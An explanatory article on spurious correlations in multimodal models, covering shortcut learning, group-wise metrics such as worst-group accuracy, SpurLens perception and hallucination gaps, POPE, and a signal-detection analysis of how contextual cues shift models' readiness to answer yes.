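# Multi-metric evaluation of spurious correlations in multimodal models

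## What is a spurious correlation in a multimodal model?

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that takes in more than one kind of data, usually text with images, video or sound. It learns statistical links from a very large collection of examples. A spurious correlation is a learned link between the right answer and something that tends to accompany it in the training data but does not make it right.

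Many photographs of surfboards also show a beach, so a model asked whether a picture contains a surfboard can often answer correctly by checking for sand and waves. The surfboard is the core feature, the evidence that determines the correct answer. The beach is a spurious cue, a feature that often accompanies the core feature but doesn't determine the answer. A decision rule that relies on the beach instead of the surfboard, or on the question's text alone, is a shortcut. Pictures fall into four groups, depending on whether they show a surfboard and whether they show a beach.

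| Picture | Is there a surfboard? | Answer from the beach alone |
|---|---|---|
| Board on a beach | Yes | Yes |
| Board in a garage | Yes | No |
| Beach without a board | No | Yes |
| Garage without a board | No | No |

Each row is a group, meaning the test examples that share one combination of correct answer and spurious cue. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng et al., 2024) defines groups the same way. The shortcut works for a board on a beach and for an empty garage, and fails for the other two groups. This is why researchers are interested in measures such as worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the model does worst.

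*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four-way split, and its fire hydrant example shows both failures in a single model. Llama-3.2, an open model from Meta, recognised hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes but 83% in unusual settings such as a warehouse. It also reported a hydrant seven times as often in street scenes without one as in random pictures without one. The misleading cue may not be the one a person would guess. In pictures without a surfboard, the strongest triggers for reporting one were paddles, wetsuits or a fishing boat, depending on the model.

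### The formal definition

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, treat an image as a set of core features plus a list of other attributes, and state the definition as a pair of conditions:

In training: P(cue | label, core features) ≫ P(cue | core features)

In a fair test: P(cue | label, core features) = P(cue | core features)

Bayes' theorem shows why this matters. The probability of a label given the whole image splits into three factors:

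P(label | image) = [P(core | label) / P(core)] × [P(cue | label, core) / P(cue | core)] × P(label)

The middle factor represents the spurious correlation. In a made-up example, suppose a picture shows a long, half-hidden shape, and one in ten such shapes in the training data is a surfboard. Of those surfboards, 90% are on a beach, compared with 5% of the other shapes. The probability of a beach is 0.9 given the label and 0.135 given the shape alone, so the middle factor is about 6.7, and the probability of a surfboard rises from 10% to 67%. For the same shape in a garage, it falls to about 1%. In a fair test the factor is 1, and the correct probability is 10% in either place. A model that still applies the factor it learned in training will report too many surfboards on beaches and too few in garages.

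If the board is clearly visible, though, the core features determine the label. Knowing the label then adds no information, and the two probabilities are equal even in training. An ideal learner would therefore use the beach only when the core features leave the label in doubt. Real networks also use it in clear cases, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the training procedure. Training minimises average error regardless of which features the model uses, so the model comes to depend on the cue whenever it is strongly predictive and easier to learn than the core features.

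### Two kinds of model

A contrastive model such as CLIP scores how well an image and a text match. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the numbers for an image more similar to those for its own caption and less similar to those for the other captions in the batch. To classify images, someone writes a sentence for each category, such as "a photo of a surfboard", and the model picks the sentence whose numbers are closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model gets no training on the task itself. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) point out in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* that this also means no later stage corrects the biases of the original training.

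In a multimodal language model, an image encoder, often CLIP's, extracts features from the picture, a connector maps them into the form in which the language model represents words, and the language model writes a text reply. The standard task is visual question answering, in which the model answers a question about an image. Many of these systems reuse an existing encoder, so they can inherit its shortcuts. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers directly on image-encoder features, without a language model. Recognition still dropped by about six percentage points on average when the spurious cues were missing, similar to the drop for the complete model Qwen2-VL.

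### Three sources of shortcuts

Most research concerns cues inside the image. *MM-SpuBench* (2024), a benchmark that covers nine types of cue, gives the example of a boot in a bathroom. Asked about the upright item next to the hygiene products, the model chooses "a container for liquids" over "a footwear object". Bathrooms often contain bottles, and the model relies more on the surroundings than on the boot itself.

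Patterns in the question text can also predict the answer. If the answer to questions that mention both surfboards and waves is usually "yes", a model can guess "yes" without the image and usually be right. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that LLaVA, a multimodal language model built on CLIP, tended to answer "Yes" when the concepts in a question often occur together, regardless of the correct answer. This finding fits poorly with the theory behind *MM-SpuBench*, which assumes that language cues are only weakly linked to particular answers.

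A model can also use one input stream to answer a question about another. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, studied models that take sound as well as images and text. In their example, a model is given a picture of a cello with the sound of a trumpet, and when asked about the sound, it describes a cello. Ordinary recordings hide this fault because the visible instrument is usually the audible one, and training rewards a correct answer whichever stream it came from. Ma and Lin therefore swapped sound and images between clips. In two model families, the image affected answers to questions about sound roughly as much as the sound did. The cello would be the core feature if the question were about what is visible, and it is a spurious cue only because the question is about what is audible.

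### A planted shortcut

Natural cues make it hard to measure how far a model will rely on a shortcut, because nobody knows exactly how much information they carry. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by planting an artificial shortcut in two collections of captioned photographs, Flickr30k and MS-COCO. The researchers gave each image a unique number unrelated to its content, then laid the digits over the picture and appended them to its captions. A baseball photograph and its description might both carry 1 0 1 9 9 2, for example.

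They then trained two contrastive models to match images with captions. CLIP started from pretrained weights, while VSE++, a much smaller model, started from scratch. The score is the sum of six percentages, which measure how often the correct match ranks in the top one, five or ten candidates, from image to caption and from caption to image. The maximum score is 600, and both models reached it when the test pairs also had matching numbers.

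Without the numbers, the scores fell sharply. CLIP scored 436 on Flickr30k, against 544 for a copy trained on unmarked data, and 149 against 448 on MS-COCO. Both scores were lower than before this training, so CLIP had lost some of its earlier ability. VSE++ fell from 409 to 3 on Flickr30k and from 364 to about 1 on MS-COCO.

The digits harmed performance because they matched across image and caption, not because they spoiled either one. When Bleeker and colleagues added digits to only the images or only the captions, which made the digits useless for matching, CLIP's performance did not drop and VSE++'s dropped very little. However, a beach is a less reliable cue for a surfboard than a unique number is for a photograph. The experiment shows what contrastive training permits when an easy and perfect cue is available, but gives little evidence of how often natural data contain one.

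### Why web-scale training does not remove shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued early on, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, that the problem would not fade as datasets grow. Many of these correlations come from the way the world is arranged. The web surely contains exceptions, such as surfboards in garages, but cows mostly stand on grass, so a larger sample of the world also contains more cows on grass.

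Qu and Xie counted how often pairs of words share a caption in LAION-400M, a set of 400 million image-text pairs, relative to what chance would give if the words were independent. They then generated pictures of a familiar object beside a second object that was likely or unlikely to appear with it. CLIP's accuracy on the familiar object had a correlation of 0.97 with the caption statistics, and was 14 points higher for the most usual 5% of pairs than for the least usual 5%. The measure corrects for how common each word is, so rare objects do not explain the gap. Accuracy on real photographs also fell by up to 10% when the researchers pasted in a small picture of an unlikely second object.

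Covering every combination is not a realistic solution. The vocabulary in that study, 21,718 words, allows about 236 million pairs, even before counting triples. One caption can cover several pairs, but captions reflect photographers' habits rather than a balanced design. Training on the pasted pictures shrank the gap from 10 points to 1 on new pictures of the same kind, but made almost no difference on the generated ones. A larger model did not help much either. The gap was 14.8 points for the smallest model Qu and Xie tried and 13.4 for the largest.

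However, *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP resists spurious cues better than linear classifiers do, and that larger versions do better than smaller ones. A survey of 194 contrastive models by Sarridis and colleagues helps reconcile the findings. On a test with one spurious cue, larger models tended to have better worst-group accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.48). On a test with two cues at once, there was almost no correlation (0.05). Among models that differed only in size, the larger ones did slightly worse on average even with one cue, which suggests that part of the larger models' apparent advantage comes from their training data.

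The amount of training data was more clearly related to robustness (0.41 on the two-cue test), and how the data was selected also mattered. On that test, models trained on a curated set of about two billion pairs averaged 78.7% in their worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. Training data can therefore reduce the problem, but increasing its volume alone helps only weakly.

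### Error, hallucination and legitimate context

A model relies on a shortcut when its answer depends on a spurious cue. For example, its answer about a surfboard changes when the beach is changed but the board stays the same. A wrong answer alone is not evidence of a shortcut, because a model can also miss a surfboard in a blurred picture or misinterpret an ambiguous word. *From What to How* lists failures in which "crane" could mean the bird or the machine. Geirhos and colleagues also distinguish shortcuts from overfitting. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new ones from the same source. A shortcut works on both and fails only when conditions change, so a test set drawn from the same source as the training data cannot expose it.

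In this field, hallucination means reporting something that is not there. Only some of it comes from shortcuts. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that captions with invented objects tended to contain objects that often occur together in the training data. But when Hosseini and colleagues removed the parts of images that showed the target object and asked Qwen2-VL about it, the model still reported the object in 50% of the images with strong cues and 37% of those without, on one dataset. The cues account for the 13-point difference, but not for the other 37 points. Shortcuts also make models miss objects that are there, like the board in the garage, and a count of hallucinations leaves those mistakes out.

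Legitimate use of context is harder to separate from spurious correlation, because context is often evidence. People recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings, as Geirhos and colleagues note, though their recognition declines much less than that of networks when the surroundings are missing. If the question is where a photograph was taken, the beach is the core feature. Giving weight to the beach is also sound when the question is what a half-hidden shape probably is, provided the pictures resemble those in training. The beach becomes a shortcut when a model is asked whether a board is visible and bases its answer on the sand, even though the rest of the picture contradicts that answer.

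The data alone don't determine which correlations are spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that used "spurious" in its statistical sense of non-causal. Much more often, the word meant that a correlation fails to generalise (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), is harmful (28%) or is unlike what a human would use (18%). Bell and Wang also complain that researchers who appeal to generalisation rarely specify the conditions a model should generalise to. The formal definition doesn't specify them either, so somebody has to decide what counts as a fair test. This is easy for the surfboard, because the task is to tell whether the picture contains a board, and a fair test can show one in a garage as well as on a beach.

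## How can one accuracy figure hide opposite failures?

Average accuracy is the share of all test examples that a model answers correctly. It is also a weighted sum of the accuracies in the separate groups:

Average accuracy = w₁ × acc₁ + w₂ × acc₂ + … + wₙ × accₙ

Here acc is the accuracy within a group and w is that group's share of the test examples. The sum can hide failures because a model can fail completely on a group with a small weight without changing the total much, and because fewer errors in one group can offset extra errors in another.

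### Small groups carry little weight

Waterbirds, a standard test for shortcuts in image classifiers, shows how much weighting alone can hide. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of each type appear on the matching background. According to Yang and colleagues, 3,498 of the 4,795 training images (73.0%) show a landbird on land, and only 56 (1.2%) show a waterbird on land. The rest show waterbirds on water (about 22.0%) or landbirds on water (about 3.8%).

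Suppose a classifier ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water. With these proportions, its average accuracy is:

0.730 × 100% + 0.220 × 100% + 0.038 × 0% + 0.012 × 0% = 95%

It gets every bird on an unusual background wrong and still scores 95%.

Two networks can have nearly the same average accuracy but very different accuracy on their worst groups, so choosing by the average can favour the network with the much worse failure. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary network for a single pass through the data, and it scored 93.8% on average but 6.7% on its worst group. A second network, trained to minimise the error of the worst group instead of the average error, scored 93.2% on average and 86.0% on its worst group.

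The people who build the test choose how much each group counts toward the average. In the Waterbirds test set, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds so that the rare groups contain enough images to measure. The classifier that uses only the background would score 50% on this test set. But when Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy, they weight the groups by their training proportions, which brings that classifier's score back to 95%.

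Different weights can even reverse the ranking of two models. Hosseini and colleagues, who developed SpurLens, also tested three open multimodal language models on Waterbirds, with a definition of "waterbird" in the prompt. The last two rows of this table show the models' group accuracies averaged with two sets of weights.

| | Qwen | LLaVA | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 94.6% | 59.3% | 94.3% |
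| Waterbird on land | 81.4% | 13.2% | 79.9% |
| Landbird on water | 64.0% | 77.4% | 39.0% |
| Landbird on land | 96.0% | 99.8% | 70.9% |
| Average, training proportions | 94.3% | 89.0% | 74.9% |
| Average, equal weights | 84.0% | 62.4% | 71.0% |

On Waterbirds, LLaVA's accuracy is 14 points higher than Llama's when groups are weighted by their training proportions, but almost 9 points lower when they are weighted equally. LLaVA's answers are the same in both comparisons. The ranking changes because LLaVA is very good at the most common group and very bad at the rarest. Hosseini and colleagues consider Waterbirds a poor guide to how such models handle real photographs, because the pictures are artificial and the models never trained on its skewed proportions, but this doesn't change how the weights affect overall accuracy.

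### Opposite errors cancel

Equal weights solve the first problem but not the second. For example, three models might answer whether a picture contains a surfboard, each tested on 100 images per group.

| Correct answers per 100 images | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board with beach | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| Board without beach | 50 | 96 | 75 |
| No board, with beach | 96 | 50 | 75 |
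| No board, without beach | 96 | 98 | 95 |
| **Average accuracy** | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy with beach | 97% | 73% | 85% |
| Accuracy without beach | 73% | 97% | 85% |

Models A, B and C all have an average accuracy of 85%, but they make different mistakes. Model A misses half the boards that are away from the beach. Model B finds nearly every board but also reports one in half the beach scenes that have none. Model C makes both mistakes, but less often. Worst-group accuracy, the best-known formal group metric, is 75% for C but 50% for both A and B, so it doesn't distinguish a model that misses boards from one that reports boards that aren't there.

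Comparing accuracy with and without the beach separates A from B, but it misses C's reliance on the beach because C's accuracy is 85% in both settings. C answers "yes" more often when there is a beach, which raises accuracy on images with a board and lowers it equally on images without one.

Exposing C takes two separate measures. Perception accuracy is how often the model says an object is present in images that contain it, and hallucination rate is how often it says so in images that don't. *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (Leng, Xing and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for models that handle images, video and sound, introduced perception accuracy and paired it with "hallucination resistance", which is 100% minus the hallucination rate. That paper abbreviates hallucination resistance to HR, while SpurLens uses HR for hallucination rate, so a high HR is good in the first paper's results and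 bad in SpurLens's.

Each measure has a spurious gap, its value on images with the cue minus its value on images without it. If half the images in each setting contain the object, accuracy is the mean of perception accuracy and hallucination resistance:

Accuracy with cue = ½ × [perception with cue + (1 − hallucination with cue)]

Accuracy without cue = ½ × [perception without cue + (1 − hallucination without cue)]

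Subtracting the second line from the first gives an identity:

**Accuracy gap = ½ × (perception gap − hallucination gap)**

For model A, the gaps are 48 and 0 points, so accuracy is 24 points higher with a beach. For model B, the gaps are 0 and 48 points, so accuracy is 24 points lower with a beach. For model C, both gaps are 20 points, so the accuracy gap is zero. The accuracy gap depends only on the difference between the two gaps, so it doesn't show how large either one is.

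How much the two gaps cancel depends on the mix of questions. If a share p of the images contains the object, both with and without the cue, the accuracy gap is p × perception gap − (1 − p) × hallucination gap. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) includes a test with one question about a present object and three about absent objects for each image. With that mix, model C would score 80% with the beach and 90% without it, which would reveal its shortcut. A model that always answered "no" would score 75%. An even split is usually meant to make a test fair, but it hides C's shortcut.

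In real models, the cancellation is often partial. The Waterbirds results show this on matched data, because water is the cue for both measures. For LLaVA, a water background raises perception accuracy by 46 points and the hallucination rate by 22, so overall accuracy is 12 points higher on water. For Llama, it raises them by 14 and 32 points, and overall accuracy is 9 points lower on water. In both models, the gap in overall accuracy is much smaller than the larger of the two effects.

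### How SpurLens measures both gaps

SpurLens looks for cues in ordinary photographs without requiring a person to guess them in advance. For each target object, GPT-4 lists 32 objects or background elements that often appear in pictures of it. GPT-4 then answers filter questions about each one, such as whether it can exist without the target, whether it is part of the target, and whether people could confuse the two. The filters reject "screen" as a cue for a laptop because a screen is part of a laptop, and "sunlight" because a detector can't reliably find it.

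OWLv2, an object detector that can search for any object by name, then scores every image for every remaining cue. The score is the detector's highest confidence in any match, or zero if it finds none. SpurLens ranks the images by this score and takes the 50 highest and 50 lowest for the two ImageNet collections, and the 100 highest and 100 lowest for COCO.

The model under test answers three versions of the same yes-or-no question about each image, beginning "Do you see a…", "Is there a…" and "Determine whether there is a…". Averaging over the three reduces the effect of wording. The spurious gap is the share of "yes" answers for the top-ranked images minus the share for the bottom-ranked images. For each object, SpurLens keeps the cue with the largest gap, then averages these gaps over objects. Keeping the largest gap inflates the result somewhat.

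The procedure runs once on images that contain the target, to measure perception, and once on images that don't, to measure hallucination. In COCO, the images without the target come from the same broad category, so the test for a fork uses pictures of other kitchen objects. When Hosseini and colleagues checked the detector against human judgement, people agreed with it on whether the cue was present in 93% of the sampled COCO images and 90% of the ImageNet ones. For 20 pairs of objects and cues, perception gaps calculated from human labels correlated at 0.988 with the automatic ones.

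The tests covered four open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The newest model, Qwen3.5, came out in February 2026. HardImageNet has 15 object types with strong cues, and the ImageNet subset has 100 types. Each table cell gives the result with the cue, then without it.

| Model | Perception, HardImageNet | Perception, ImageNet subset | Perception, COCO | Hallucination, ImageNet subset | Hallucination, COCO |
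|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 99.3 / 93.4 | 98.4 / 91.7 | 95.3 / 80.1 | 12.1 / 0.5 | 13.5 / 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 98.0 / 88.2 | 97.0 / 83.3 | 96.9 / 86.4 | 18.8 / 1.9 | 6.8 / 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 93.1 / 78.1 | 90.6 / 72.9 | 95.0 / 80.0 | 9.0 / 0.5 | 18.1 / 3.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 96.0 / 82.8 | 93.0 / 77.3 | 95.6 / 79.6 | 18.4 / 1.0 | 21.8 / 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 / 82.4 | 95.7 / 83.8 | 88.0 / 67.6 | 5.2 / 0.2 | 11.2 / 1.4 |

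Every model misses more objects when the cue is absent and reports more objects that aren't there when the cue is present. Qwen3.5 has the smallest gaps on COCO but larger ones than its predecessor Qwen2-VL on the ImageNet collections. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank models, and each model's figures are indeed based on its own set of strongest cues. They also give some results for GPT-5, which recognised gymnastic horizontal bars 22.7 points more often when there was a foam pit in the picture.

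Averaging can also hide hallucinations when few test images contain the cue. Llama-3.2's hallucination rate on COCO is 18.1% with the cue and 3.8% without it. If 2% of the object-free images in a test contained the cue, the overall rate would be only 4.1%.

### Where the gaps come from

Pictures with and without a surfboard differ in many ways besides the board. Hosseini and colleagues made a closer comparison by removing the object from its own picture. An image encoder divides a picture into small patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that the model processes. The researchers deleted every token whose patch overlapped the object. As a check, they filled the deleted area of one picture with random noise and asked Qwen2-VL whether anything was wrong, and the model reported no problem.

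On COCO, the three models reported the deleted object in 35% to 40% of the pictures with strong cues and in 15% to 16% of those without. Both rates are far higher than in the ordinary hallucination test. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the incomplete pictures are unlike anything the models trained on, so the absolute rates probably overstate everyday hallucination. The difference of about 20 points is better evidence of the cues' effect, because both sets of pictures had objects deleted in the same way. Two of the models also answered "yes" for 4% to 7% of black images, which contain no visual cues.

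Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on image-encoder features, and the classifiers' average perception gap was about the same as the full Qwen2-VL's. They measured the gap on the pictures with the most and fewest cues, which they had kept out of the training data, and the classifiers' gap shrank with more training data. But the objects with large gaps in the classifiers were often not those with large gaps in the full model, and the correlation was only 0.25. The encoder therefore seems to account for part of the bias, but the similar averages make its share look larger than the object-by-object comparison supports.

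### Two large gaps and almost no change in accuracy

Llama-3.2's COCO results are very close to model C's. With the cue, it recognises 95.0% of the objects that are there and correctly rejects 81.9% of those that aren't. Without the cue, the figures are 80.0% and 96.2%. Recognition is therefore 15.0 points higher with the cue (the perception gap), and correct rejection is 14.3 points lower (the hallucination gap). Balanced accuracy, the mean of the two rates, changes by only half the difference between these gaps, or about 0.35 points, from about 88.1% without the cue to 88.5% with it. A researcher who compared only accuracy would conclude that the surroundings hardly matter to this model.

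This combination is an illustrative calculation, not a result that Hosseini and colleagues report. SpurLens chose the strongest cue separately for each measure. For surfboards and Qwen3.5, for example, it was a beach for perception and a paddle for hallucination. The perception figures also include three kinds of object that the hallucination figures leave out, because COCO's labels often miss them. The two gaps are similar enough in size to cancel, but we can't tell from the data whether they cancel for any single cue. For the other four models, which have perception gaps of 10 to 20 points, the same calculation gives accuracy gaps between −1.6 and +5.3 points.

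### Sensitivity and readiness to say yes

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, can describe what the cue changes. It assumes that an observer weighs the evidence on each trial and says "yes" when it passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the theory to language models and defines two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the typical evidence when the signal is present and when it is absent, measured in units of the evidence's spread. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those two typical values. It is positive when the observer is cautious about saying "yes" and negative when the observer says it readily.

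Both come from the hit rate H, which here is perception accuracy, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the hallucination rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is about 1.64 and z(5%) is about −1.64.

Two models tested by Leng and colleagues had nearly equal accuracy but opposite biases. Each was asked whether particular sounds occurred in audio clips. GroundingGPT, an open model, answered "yes" every time, which gave it a perception accuracy of 100% and a hallucination resistance of 0%. Reka-core, a commercial model, scored 25% and 76%. Their overall accuracies were 50% and 50.5%, close to chance. Both have a d′ close to zero, so neither could tell the sounds that occurred from those that didn't. But their criteria differ, at about −2.8 for GroundingGPT, which reflects its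 bias toward "yes", and about +0.7 for Reka-core, which reflects a bias toward "no".

GroundingGPT's figure needs a small correction because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. The usual correction adds half a "yes" to each count and one question to each total. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the same correction in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, where they ask models whether two photographs show the same animal. They chose signal detection because a model that answers only yes or no has a single fixed threshold, so its accuracy mixes its ability to tell animals apart with its preference for one answer.

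Here are the same calculations for the invented model C and for Llama-3.2 on COCO.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C, without cue | 75% | 5% | 2.32 | +0.49 |
| Model C, with cue | 95% | 25% | 2.32 | −0.49 |
| Llama-3.2, without cue | 80.0% | 3.8% | 2.62 | +0.47 |
| Llama-3.2, with cue | 95.0% | 18.1% | 2.56 | −0.37 |

Llama-3.2's sensitivity stays near 2.6 while its criterion moves by more than 0.8. On these figures, the cue mostly changes how readily the model answers "yes" and hardly affects how well it separates present objects from absent ones.

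One would expect this from a model that treats the cue as extra evidence for the object. Under Bayes' theorem, the cue multiplies the odds of the object by some factor, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold. In the bell-curve model, that factor is e raised to the power of d′ times the shift in the criterion. For Llama-3.2 it is about e^(2.6 × 0.83), or roughly 8.6, so the model answers as if the cue made the odds of the object almost nine times higher.

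These calculations use rates averaged over many objects, and they too are affected by the separate choice of cues. Waterbirds again provides a matched check, with a more mixed result. When the background changes from land to water, the criterion moves further than d′ in all three models, but Qwen and LLaVA also become worse at telling the birds apart. Qwen's d′ falls from 2.65 to 1.96 and LLaVA's from 1.71 to 0.99. Llama's d′ hardly changes, from 1.39 to 1.30, while its criterion drops from −0.14 to −0.93.

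Signal detection theory assumes that bias (the criterion) can change without changing sensitivity (d′). *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this in language models that judged whether texts were written by AI. The researchers told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. Some models gave nearly the same answer to every text whatever the stated share, which makes d′ hard to measure. In the 14 comparisons without this problem, the criterion shifted reliably in all 14 and d′ in only three. That supports using the theory for such models, although the experiment used only text and stated the odds explicitly, rather than testing a visual cue such as a beach in the background.

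Strong cues also affect Qwen2-VL when it isn't answering a yes-or-no question. Hosseini and colleagues asked it to describe COCO images in detail, using a prompt that named no object. Its descriptions mentioned the absent target in 8.8% of the images with strong cues and 1.4% of those without.

### Why better prompts did not close the gaps

A model can hallucinate because it can't tell whether an object is there or because it says "yes" on too little evidence, a distinction that *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) also draws. It helps to explain why prompting did little in Hosseini and colleagues' tests. They tried five changes on Qwen2-VL, Llama-3.2 and LLaVA:

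- taking a majority vote over three wordings of the question
- asking for a description of the image first
- telling the model to look for key details and beware of misleading backgrounds
- giving it a list of possible misleading cues
- naming the single strongest cue that SpurLens had found

The majority vote helped slightly but consistently. The other methods mostly reduced one type of error while increasing the other. Asking for a description first cut Qwen2-VL's hallucination rate on images with cues from 9.5% to 4.0%, but lowered its perception accuracy on images without cues from 91.9% to 82.3%. The warning about backgrounds had the reverse effect on LLaVA. Its perception accuracy rose from 91.4% to 99.2% with cues and from 85.2% to 91.2% without, but its hallucination rate with cues nearly doubled, from 12.5% to 24.6%. When given the list of cues, Llama-3.2 recognised only 73.3% of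 objects in images with cues, down from 95.1%.

Most of these prompts seem to have made the models more or less willing to say "yes" in general, which can't remove a bias that depends on the picture. If a model's threshold for saying "yes" is lower for a beach scene than for a garage, raising both thresholds by the same amount leaves the difference unchanged. Even when the prompt named the strongest cue, Qwen2-VL's perception gap grew from 6.2 to 8.1 points.

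### POPE and the yes-ratio

An earlier benchmark, POPE, also reported more than accuracy. Li, Du and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) because the existing method, which counted invented objects in captions, was unstable. The share of LLaVA's captions containing an invented object rose from 32.7% when they asked for "a short caption" to 62.7% when they asked for "a brief description".

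POPE instead uses questions of the form "Is there a … in the image?", with equal numbers of present and absent objects. It selects absent objects in three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from those that most often accompany the objects in the picture. The last method, called adversarial, directly tests for spurious cues. According to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025), a later version has 27,000 questions, with 500 images from each of three datasets and six questions per image for each method.

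Besides accuracy, POPE reports recall, precision and the yes-ratio. Recall is the same as perception accuracy, precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and the yes-ratio is the share of all answers that are "yes". When the absent objects were chosen at random, LLaVA had an accuracy of 54.4%, a recall of 99.8%, a precision of 52.3% and a yes-ratio of 95.4%. A model that guesses could have the same accuracy, but the other figures show that LLaVA said "yes" to almost everything, including about 91% of the absent objects.

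POPE also reports the F1 score, which combines precision and recall but favours models that answer "yes". Always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 67%, while always answering "no" gives zero, although both have an accuracy of 50%. LLaVA's F1 was 68.7%.

*HallusionBench* (2023) added two checks. One is the yes-ratio minus the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes", which should be close to zero. The other is the share of wrong answers that are "yes", which should be close to one half. These checks distinguish surfboard models A and B from a model with no bias, but they do not distinguish C from one.

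| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Recall | 74% | 96% | 85% |
| Precision | 95% | 79% | 85% |
| Yes-ratio | 39% | 61% | 50% |
| Share of wrong answers that are "yes" | 13% | 87% | 50% |

Model A answers "yes" too rarely and model B too often, and every measure listed below accuracy reflects this. Model C passes every check because it answers "yes" too often when there is a beach and too rarely when there isn't, and these errors cancel out. Its bias appears only when the yes-ratio is calculated separately for images with a beach (60%) and without one (40%).

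The yes-ratio and accuracy contain the same information as the hit and false-alarm rates. *Collinear features impair visual detection by rats*, a 2011 study of animal vision, describes how to rotate a graph of one pair into a graph of the other. With equal numbers of present and absent objects, accuracy depends on the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and the yes-ratio depends on their sum. For Llama-3.2 on COCO, the cue leaves accuracy near 88% but raises the yes-ratio from 42% to 57%.

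Researchers still sometimes treat POPE accuracy as a measure of hallucination. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) interprets higher accuracy as fewer invented objects. That may be true of the models in that study, but accuracy also rises when a model misses fewer objects that are present. If model A learned to recognise 90 of the 100 boards away from the beach instead of 50, its accuracy would rise from 85% to 95% while its number of hallucinations stayed the same.

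POPE's adversarial questions reveal cue-driven hallucination if their false-alarm rate is compared with the rate for random objects. But POPE doesn't divide its questions about present objects in a similar way, such as by separating surfboards on beaches from surfboards in garages. It can therefore detect model B's mistakes in beach scenes, but it can't show that model A misses surfboards because the beach is absent.

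## Which group-wise metrics expose a shortcut, and what does each miss?

If a test labels every image for both the object and the cue, researchers can calculate accuracy separately in each group. One yes-or-no cue gives four accuracies and two cues give eight, which most papers condense into one or two figures. The accuracy of a group g is:

acc_g = correct answers in group g / examples in group g

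Six common measures summarise the results in different ways:

Worst-group accuracy = the smallest acc_g

Group-balanced accuracy = (acc₁ + acc₂ + … + acc_G) / G, where G is the number of groups

Worst-class accuracy = the smallest value, over all labels y, of: correct answers among examples labelled y / examples labelled y

Average-to-worst gap = average accuracy − worst-group accuracy

Worst-case precision = the smallest value, over all labels y, of: correct "y" answers / all "y" answers

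Expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

The last metric compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. It sorts the N answers into bins by confidence. Each bin b has n_b answers, an accuracy acc_b and an average confidence conf_b.

| Metric | What it detects | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | Failure in one group, however small | The type of error, or failure in groups nobody defined |
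| Group-balanced accuracy | Weak results in rare groups | Opposite errors that cancel |
| Worst-class accuracy | A bias toward one answer, without any cue labels | A cue that shifts errors between groups of the same class |
| Average-to-worst gap | Uneven accuracy | Accuracy that is equally poor everywhere |
| Worst-case precision | Too many false alarms for one answer | Which group the false alarms come from |
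| Calibration error | Too much or too little confidence overall | Overconfidence in one group that underconfidence in another offsets |

The three surfboard models A, B and C all have a group-balanced accuracy of 85%. Worst-class accuracy is 74% for A and B but 85% for C, so C looks unbiased on that metric. Worst-group accuracy reflects C's weakness, but it can't distinguish a shortcut from a general preference for one answer. For example, a model that always answers "yes" and a model that answers from the beach alone both score 0% in their worst groups, though their accuracies differ when each group is reported separately.

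Calibration error can miss a shortcut. Suppose a model always reports 90% confidence, and it is right about every picture in the groups that make up 90% of a test and wrong about every other picture. Its calibration error is zero even though its worst-group accuracy is also zero.

### The argument for the worst group

Worst-group accuracy comes from the 2019 paper by Sagawa and colleagues, who wanted models to withstand a change in the mix of groups. Nobody knows exactly what the mix will be when a model is used. For any mix, the expected error is the average of the group errors, weighted by each group's share. This average is highest when the mix contains only the group with the largest error, so worst-group accuracy is the lowest average accuracy that any mix of these groups can produce. Choosing the model with the highest worst-group accuracy is a minimax choice, because it minimises the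 maximum expected error.

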